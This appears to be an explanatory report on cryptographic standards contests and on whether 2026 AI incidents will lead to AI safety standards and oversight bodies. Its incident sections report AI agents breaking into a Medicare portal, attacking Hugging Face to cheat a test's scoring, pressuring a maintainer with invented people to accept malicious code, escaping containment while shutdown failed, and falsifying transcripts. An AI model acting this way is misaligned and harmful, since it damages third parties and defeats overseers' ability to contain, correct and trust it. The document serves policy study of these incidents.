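SIKE, which was based on an idea from 2011, was one of those kept for study. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden route between two elliptic curves, but the system also required each user to publish where the route took certain points. A few weeks after NIST's announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to find the route using this extra information and a theorem from 1997. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core to recover a key from a version that was supposed to be as hard to attack as AES with a 128-bit key. Microsoft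 paid them the $50,000 prize it had offered for breaking smaller versions, and SIKE's designers accepted that the system was insecure.

The case of SIKE suggests that years of study are a poor measure of how well a system has been tested. SIKE survived 11 years of study and three rounds of the contest before it was broken. That is a fair criticism of the contest, although NIST had held SIKE back because it wanted more study. Few people understood the mathematics behind SIKE, and fewer knew the theorem that broke it. A system that many specialists have attacked in different ways for five years may deserve more trust than one that a handful have examined for ten.

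NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies on hash functions. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. It had declined to name a backup for AES, but the attacks on SIKE and Rainbow had since shown that schemes based on one kind of mathematics could be broken suddenly.

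### Factoring records and the retirement of old keys

RSA, a public-key system from 1977, is the best example of how cryptographers retire a standard gradually as they measure progress in attacking it. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The larger ones have served as a public measure of attackers' progress.

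| Date of record | Size of number | Reported work |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 bits | |
| 2005 | 663 bits | |
| 2009 | 768 bits | under 2,000 core-years |
| 2020 | 829 bits | about 2,700 core-years |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | about 30 GPU-years |

The early figures are in ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, and the 2020 figure is in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). A core-year is a year's work by one processor core, while a GPU is a graphics chip that does many calculations at once, so the two units are not comparable.

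AI agents helped set both records in 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of the 862-bit number online. He gave few details and suggested, probably as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper. Hall points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that the lack of detail hardly mattered, since anyone could check the factor by dividing the number by it. According to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, GPUs and AI agents did much of the work.

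Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896, using the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The run took ten days and used the equivalent of roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously, based on figures in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains little besides the number and its two primes. The primes end in 919 and 489, and multiplying these endings gives 449,391, which matches the last three digits of RSA-896, 391. A computer can check the other 267 digits instantly.

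These records let people estimate the work needed to break larger keys. With the best published method, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). By that formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or about 900 GPU-years. A company with 11,000 GPUs could do that in about a month. A 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) also considers 2048-bit keys still out of reach for ordinary computers. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that in November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys, but not 2048-bit ones.

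NIST stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. The team that set the 2009 record had expected such keys to become vulnerable within a decade and urged people to adopt the standards for longer keys. Its forecast proved a little pessimistic. Standards bodies could act early because each record showed how much safety remained. The public had no comparable series of smaller successes against DES until 1997, and NIST was still approving DES for general use a year before Deep Crack.

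### Attacks that AI models find and companies withhold

In November 2026, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the contest's main winners (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). It gave the results to outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them.

Those cryptographers judged the attack to be far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards with it, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need fewer operations but are still infeasible. The discovery matters because it shows that if designers enlarged the building blocks of these lattices, security against a quantum computer would rise much more slowly than experts had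 believed. The standards instead keep the blocks at one size and add more of them. CIRG expects improved attacks soon and wants NIST to standardise more systems that use other kinds of mathematics. It also asks AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how hard they tried. That is sensible after SIKE, since a failed attack is informative only if people know how much effort went into it.

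So far this resembles the open testing that the AES entrants went through. But on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, which was already urging a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Two days before the announcement, NIST (2026) had said that it remained confident in those standards.

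NIST had worried about a similar problem during the AES contest. If the NSA had reported a classified weakness in a candidate, NIST might have had to reject the candidate without saying why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed the problem, found no good solution and hoped it would not arise. It did not arise during the contest, but it did in 2026, for systems already in use. Withholding the attacks gives defenders time, and the companies can reasonably argue that publishing them would help criminals. But outside researchers cannot check how urgent the danger is, so users have to rely on what two companies and a government tell them.

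### What made the contests work

Entrants knew in advance what an attacker was allowed to do. An AES attacker could know the whole design and choose messages for the victim to encrypt. For the post-quantum contest, NIST defined security levels by comparison with known tasks, such as searching for a 128-bit AES key. When someone found an attack that took less work than the required level, the designers could not easily dismiss the attacker as unrealistic. The dispute over DES lasted 20 years partly because people disagreed about which attackers the cipher had to resist.

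Because the designs were public, outsiders could try to break them, and the attempts required few resources. Castryck and Decru's attack relied on a theorem and ran on a single processor core. Attackers could also practise on small targets, such as ciphers with fewer rounds or shorter RSA numbers, which showed the field how close they were to breaking the full versions. Any field that wants to copy these contests, including AI evaluation, would need its own small targets that predict how the large ones will behave.

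The contests gave rivals a reason to look for one another's mistakes, but this only worked if the host was neutral. NIST had no entry in the AES contest and the NSA chose not to submit one, so NIST avoided the suspicion that it had rigged the result. By contrast, the Dual_EC_DRBG generator that NIST published came from the NSA, which also advised NIST on security.

Even a good contest tests only a cipher's design. A sound cipher can still leak its key if a programmer implements it badly, and most attackers look for flaws in deployed software instead of attacking the mathematics. A public contest also cannot rule out that someone secretly knows of an attack. IBM and the NSA knew about Biham and Shamir's attack 16 years before the two published it.

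### Did government purchasing do the work?

A sceptic might say that companies adopted DES and AES because the US government was a huge customer, and that the contests were mostly a way of choosing what it would buy. There is a good deal of truth in this, and the pressure from government purchasing is especially clear in late 2026. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030. Few companies would rebuild their systems that quickly because of a mathematical argument alone.

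But government purchasing had less influence in the 1990s than this suggests. NIST could not force anyone to use its standards, agencies could waive them, and Smid recalls that several were slow to adopt even DES. The government backed both SKIPJACK and AES, but SKIPJACK failed while AES spread around the world. The comparison is imperfect because only SKIPJACK came with escrow. Still, American purchasing probably could not have persuaded foreign companies to trust a cipher they could not examine.

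Some systems have also spread ahead of government demand or without it. Google's Chrome browser began using an early version of ML-KEM by default in April 2024, four months before NIST published the standard. ChaCha20, a cipher by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, protects a large share of mobile web traffic although NIST has never approved it. By contrast, official approval and a reported payment put the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG into products despite public warnings. Government purchasing seems to spread whatever the government has approved, good or bad. Open testing explains why people with no obligation to the US government also adopted AES.

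Open testing has not persuaded every government to rely on AES. China and Russia have published their own national ciphers, which foreign cryptographers have studied. Both countries objected to depending on a standard that the United States controls, so they had reason to want their own ciphers even without finding a flaw in AES.

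## Whether AI incidents are the kind that produce standards

Breaking a cipher in a contest harms nobody outside it, but in the summer of 2026, AI models that companies and a government institute were testing or using for research attacked organisations that had no part in the work. Nobody is known to have died. According to the accident view, such events are likely to lead to a standard only if they have visible victims, an agreed cause, an available remedy and a capable sponsor.

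### The incidents, June to September 2026

In June, researchers at OpenAI had an agent study public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Investigators have found no sign that it reached personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a general mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly confirmed the breach on 24 September.

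The most serious incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a test of how well its models could hack. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. Within days about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials but had apparently not tampered with public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

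Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study AI risk, then spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report, and the investigation did not cover its planned fixes. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

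The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Claude tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI investigated the incident itself, found no real-world harm and planned an outside review by METR.

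On 20 September an OpenAI research model that should have had only an offline copy of the web began sending queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI published the facts itself and stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026).

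| Incident | Visible victims | Agreed cause | Ready remedy | Able sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | a government | under investigation | in outline | yes, within Australia |
| Hugging Face, July | one company | partly | partly | OpenAI, for its own tests |
| AISI exercise, July | a software project, unharmed | partly | partly | AISI, for its own tests |
| OpenAI research model, September | none known | yes, for the escape | partly | OpenAI, for its own tests |

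### Victims the public hardly sees

A hacked company and a statistics portal are unlikely to move the public the way the 58 deaths at the Brockton shoe factory did. Some of the harm was more personal, as when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. She reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most of which are not known to have hurt anyone.

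The incidents still got a great deal of political attention, partly because one of the victims was a government. Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late warning (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

### Agreement on the motive, less on the fault

Investigators broadly agree that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to solve a test. OpenAI's August technical report describes the attack as a by-product of that effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Specialists call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the tester did not intend.

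It is less clear which fault a standard should correct. Many of the agents at OpenAI had received impossible tasks by accident, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. Better test design might have prevented much of the trouble. But AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Containment also failed at OpenAI, and the models' training had not taught them to stop.

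Alternatively, Claude may have thought the people it targeted were part of the exercise. AISI could not tell at first. It later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against that explanation, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

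At Brockton, five experts agreed that the boiler explosion was caused by one defect in one kind of seam. A committee on AI testing would have to decide how strict the requirements should be for the test, the container and the model, and different people would have to pay to meet each set of requirements.

### A remedy that failed after a month

Containment is the problem closest to having a ready remedy. AISI already had guidelines on sandboxes, the sealed environments where evaluators run risky tests, and parts of what went wrong at OpenAI have simple fixes. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

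OpenAI's experience supports them. The company announced stronger controls on 18 August, and the next escape came 33 days later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to run, was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring caught the escape, but nothing stopped the model promptly.

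A standard could require a test for that weakness, in which an evaluator triggers the alarm on purpose and times how long the run takes to stop. In September, the run took more than two and a half hours to stop. The standard would also have to specify the maximum time allowed and who measures it. Without such details, a containment standard would resemble the steamboat law of 1838, which required inspections but prescribed no test.

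It is also unclear who would sponsor the standards. Australia wants to act, but the companies that build these models are American, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could impose rules on themselves. Among governments, the European Commission may be the best placed, since it can already demand answers from these companies.

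### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Unlike the summer's incidents, these failures were visible to a large number of ordinary people, many of whom suspected AI.

The evidence did not support them. Microsoft said that its own outage was not caused by AI. AI was indirectly connected, because organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can break things.

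A safety evaluation of a frontier model would not have prevented any of this, except perhaps by slowing the discovery of flaws, which has its own drawbacks. Useful rules would cover how organisations test and install urgent repairs. The episode resembles the years when people blamed boiler explosions on hydrogen, in that a frightened legislature could easily have written a rule for the wrong cause. The public may also be slower to believe the next warning if this one looks like a false alarm.

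### What the incidents changed, and what was already coming

OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's August report also promised a centralised process for responding to incidents.

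AISI now requires a specific justification for giving a test internet access. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent during a run, and adding checks to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. These changes could matter more for a future standard than OpenAI's changes, because AISI tests several companies' models and can apply the same procedure to all of them.

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' evaluation results.

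Calls for common rules increased in September. Twenty-two countries signed a statement on the 21st asking for global oversight, and two days later Altman asked the UN Security Council for strong global standards. OpenAI also said it wanted mandatory national requirements and would work on industry standards with or without government support.

Not all of this came from the incidents. OpenAI (2026) had published a framework for complying with Californian and EU law on 28 May, before any of them. The US government's voluntary tests of models' hacking ability date from an executive order of 2 June, although officials finished the details only in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Albanese was already planning national AI standards in late August (MLex, 2026, *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license*), about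 two weeks before OpenAI told his government about the Medicare breach. The breach gave him a reason to hurry and perhaps some material for the legislation.

The cause of the calls for regulation is less clear. Mills attributes them to the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed, while The Straits Times also cites public warnings from researchers who had resigned. The incidents most clearly caused the pauses, the new procedures at OpenAI and AISI, the Australian review and the Commission's questions. None of these is a consensus standard, but only five months have passed, and Massachusetts needed three years after Brockton.

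### Near-misses as a substitute for disaster

People who think AI can get standards without a catastrophe often point to aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US government created one in 1976. Pilots report their errors to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

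AI may suit this approach even better. An exploding boiler destroys much of the evidence, whereas agents leave long written records, often including their reasoning. There are also plenty of cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 and wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. Those researchers could run the models involved and study their training data. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that disclosure, audits and incident reporting in aviation and clinical trials provide reliable information that private incentives do not.

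The records aren't always reliable, though. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, all on a small scale. Incident rates can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of one set of runs, but those tests had no solution inside the sandbox. In AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, but the runs were not independent because later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. A reporting standard would have to define an incident and require reports to give the number of runs and the test conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to supply a common measure of severity. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale for loss of control.

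People who expect firms to act only after deaths can cite the same air crash, because the 92 deaths led to the reporting system and the United crew's escape did not. Likewise, the blown fuses on the Therac-20 attracted little notice until the same software flaw had killed patients treated with its successor. Near-misses are easy to explain away, and according to Mills, some people at OpenAI already regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. A firm that pauses training also risks falling behind competitors that continue. Air crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas the METR and Redwood team could work only on terms that OpenAI agreed to.

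This position goes too far if it means companies do nothing until someone dies, since OpenAI has stopped training twice. It is more convincing as a claim about common rules. A company can learn from a near-miss and fix its own systems, but it has no power over its competitors, and disasters have often given somebody that power. Waiting for a disaster would be a terrible plan. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

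The next year or two should provide better evidence of whether near-misses are enough to produce standards. If they are, developers that had no part in the Hugging Face attack will adopt the same containment tests as OpenAI and cite the attack as a reason. Victims will hear about incidents within days instead of months, and there will be fewer escapes per thousand comparable runs. If it takes deaths, each company will keep repairing its latest fault while drafts of common standards stall. Committee drafts would be better evidence than a new standard, which could have come from work that began before June. If a committee adds a requirement to time the shutdown that its earlier drafts lacked, the failure of 20 September probably contributed.

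## Whether leading AI developers will bind themselves to common rules

Leading AI developers may accept common rules because they benefit from them, as the incumbent view predicts, but announcing a rule is easy. A company has bound itself only if breaking the rule would cost it more than it would gain. Suppose that skipping the agreed tests lets a developer release a model a month early, which is worth $500 million, and that inspectors catch half of such cases. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make this unprofitable. Losing major customers, or the right to sell the model, could have the same effect.

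### What the developers already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum says it identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies share information about safety. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum advises its members but has no power to inspect or penalise them.

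The Frontier Model Forum's *Safety Frameworks Workstream* describes a project on the safety frameworks that developers publish about their own models. In a safety framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises protections if a model has them. For example, it may promise stronger security against theft once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Sixteen companies agreed to common commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). An outside review that December still gave six leading developers low scores. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks with international risk management standards and found both overlaps and differences.

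AI developers' safety frameworks only weakly constrain them because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company facing competition, but it means a less careful competitor could lead OpenAI to loosen its own requirements. California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, though each company still decides what goes into it.

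In the newest arrangement, outside evaluators work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

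These terms are much better than six days of access after an attack. But the assessors are there because two companies invited them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Each group at OpenAI also works within its own agreed scope, so clean reports on the two companies may not cover the same things.

### A standards body modelled on a financial regulator

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy summarise the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days later. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States.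 Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need top specialists and a great deal of computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers.

Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

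On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. 李 recounts that some members doubted the US government's own testing centre had the resources to keep up, and wanted SAFA to run tests too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was among the people discussed for scientific adviser. She is clearly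 qualified, but METR is also a likely auditor, so she would have to stay out of decisions about certifying it.

The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the first round of evaluations. These developers could come under the rules later if their models crossed a capability threshold. SAFA would set that threshold, so three companies would decide when their competitors needed testing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them, according to The Straits Times.

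In late September, SAFA still had no chief executive or membership rules, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Within days, the White House announced a looser arrangement with more companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor that assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports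 and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a government-backed regulator, but they signed this accord, under which each company designs its own controls and hires its own auditor. The incumbent view would predict roughly this outcome.

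On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had not acted on those concerns. An internal safety team is useful only if executives listen to it when a launch is at stake. The board committee is supposed to help ensure that they do, but directors also want the launch to succeed.

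In early December the companies agreed on a schedule with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

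This sequence is backwards. An accountant checks a company's books against existing accounting standards, but these auditors may start a month before their clients have written any minimum standards, and each client will write its own. Nobody has agreed on what qualifies someone to audit a frontier model either, which was to be one of SAFA's jobs. Two auditors could both approve their clients in February after checking quite different things.

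### How FINRA binds brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its member firms fund it, mainly through fees. American law generally requires any firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers, outages and other failures.

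SAFA would have no such law behind it, so OpenAI could leave and keep selling its models. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If three AI companies funded a body equally, losing one would cut its income by a third, and its staff would know this when drafting a critical report.

FINRA's examiners also have settled rules, such as how much capital a broker must hold, and they can compare a firm's claims with bank records. Even so, FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that they did not regulate.

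Copying FINRA's strongest power, expulsion, would also require government involvement. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If a private body could block a company from releasing a model in the United States, as Hassabis eventually wants, the company would very likely bring the same kind of case.

### Five problems and a proposed separation

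Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modeled on FINRA is a reasonable idea but see five unsolved problems. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. The first problem is independence, since companies that pay for their own evaluation have some influence over it. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, though critics worry that the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest too.

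Overseeing AI developers raises a national security problem that overseeing brokers never did. A test that shows how a model could help build a weapon produces dangerous information, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took over the body to protect it, outsiders would see little of its work. If the body avoided sensitive subjects, the government might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

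The third problem is legitimacy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Evaluators also need guaranteed access to models, and they need skilled testers, most of whom now work for the developers. Finally, the science of measurement is unsettled, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer updates its model.

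The Council on Foreign Relations article's main remedy is to divide three jobs among separate organisations with separate funding. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. Industry would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks. A third organisation, independent of the other two, would carry out the evaluations.

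This is a good division of labour because a company that pays for a common test environment has less opportunity to skew the result than one that pays the person who sets the pass mark. A company can still refuse to give evaluators access to its model, though. Governments are the obvious source of the neutral money this arrangement also needs, but the US government has so far preferred that companies police themselves.

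### Three records of self-regulation

American nuclear operators have the best record of binding themselves to common rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor grades. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Federal regulation also became stricter in those years, so not all of the decline was due to INPO.

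Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that the operators cooperated because a serious accident at one plant could have shut them all. Even so, INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's leadership a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

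Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear one another's accidents, but they also compete for customers. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so customers did not switch to another operator when theirs got a bad grade. An AI company that admits to failing a test could quickly lose customers to a competitor.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows that common rules without penalties can fail to make firms improve faster. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American manufacturers' association made the programme's safety and environmental codes a condition of membership. The association did not at first require outside inspections or punish members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to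 be dirtier than comparable firms when they joined, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members.

A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar ones between 1988 and 2001 and found that taking part raised toxic air pollution by 15.9%. The programme may have protected firms from pressure that would otherwise have made them cut pollution. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests it had recognised the weakness.

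Credit-rating agencies show the danger of letting companies pay their own assessors. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used the years between as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher grades on average than Standard & Poor's did. Once both charged issuers, the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's had raised its grades.

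The damage became obvious in the financial crisis. Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. Issuers could switch to another agency if they disliked a grade. Under the White House accord, an AI company can choose its auditor in much the same way.

A fairly cheap change can reduce this pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Six AI companies could pay into a similar fund, although so few groups can evaluate frontier models that random assignment would have few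 to choose from.

The table compares these bodies with the two arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Can a firm stay out? | Main penalty | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | brokers | no | expulsion from the business | the SEC approves its rules |
| INPO | nuclear operators | in theory, but none does | peer pressure and dearer insurance | a regulator can close plants |
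| Responsible Care, early years | chemical firms | yes | almost none | none |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | the firms being graded | yes, or change agency | a low grade | light supervision |
| SAFA, as planned | probably AI developers | yes | undecided | none |
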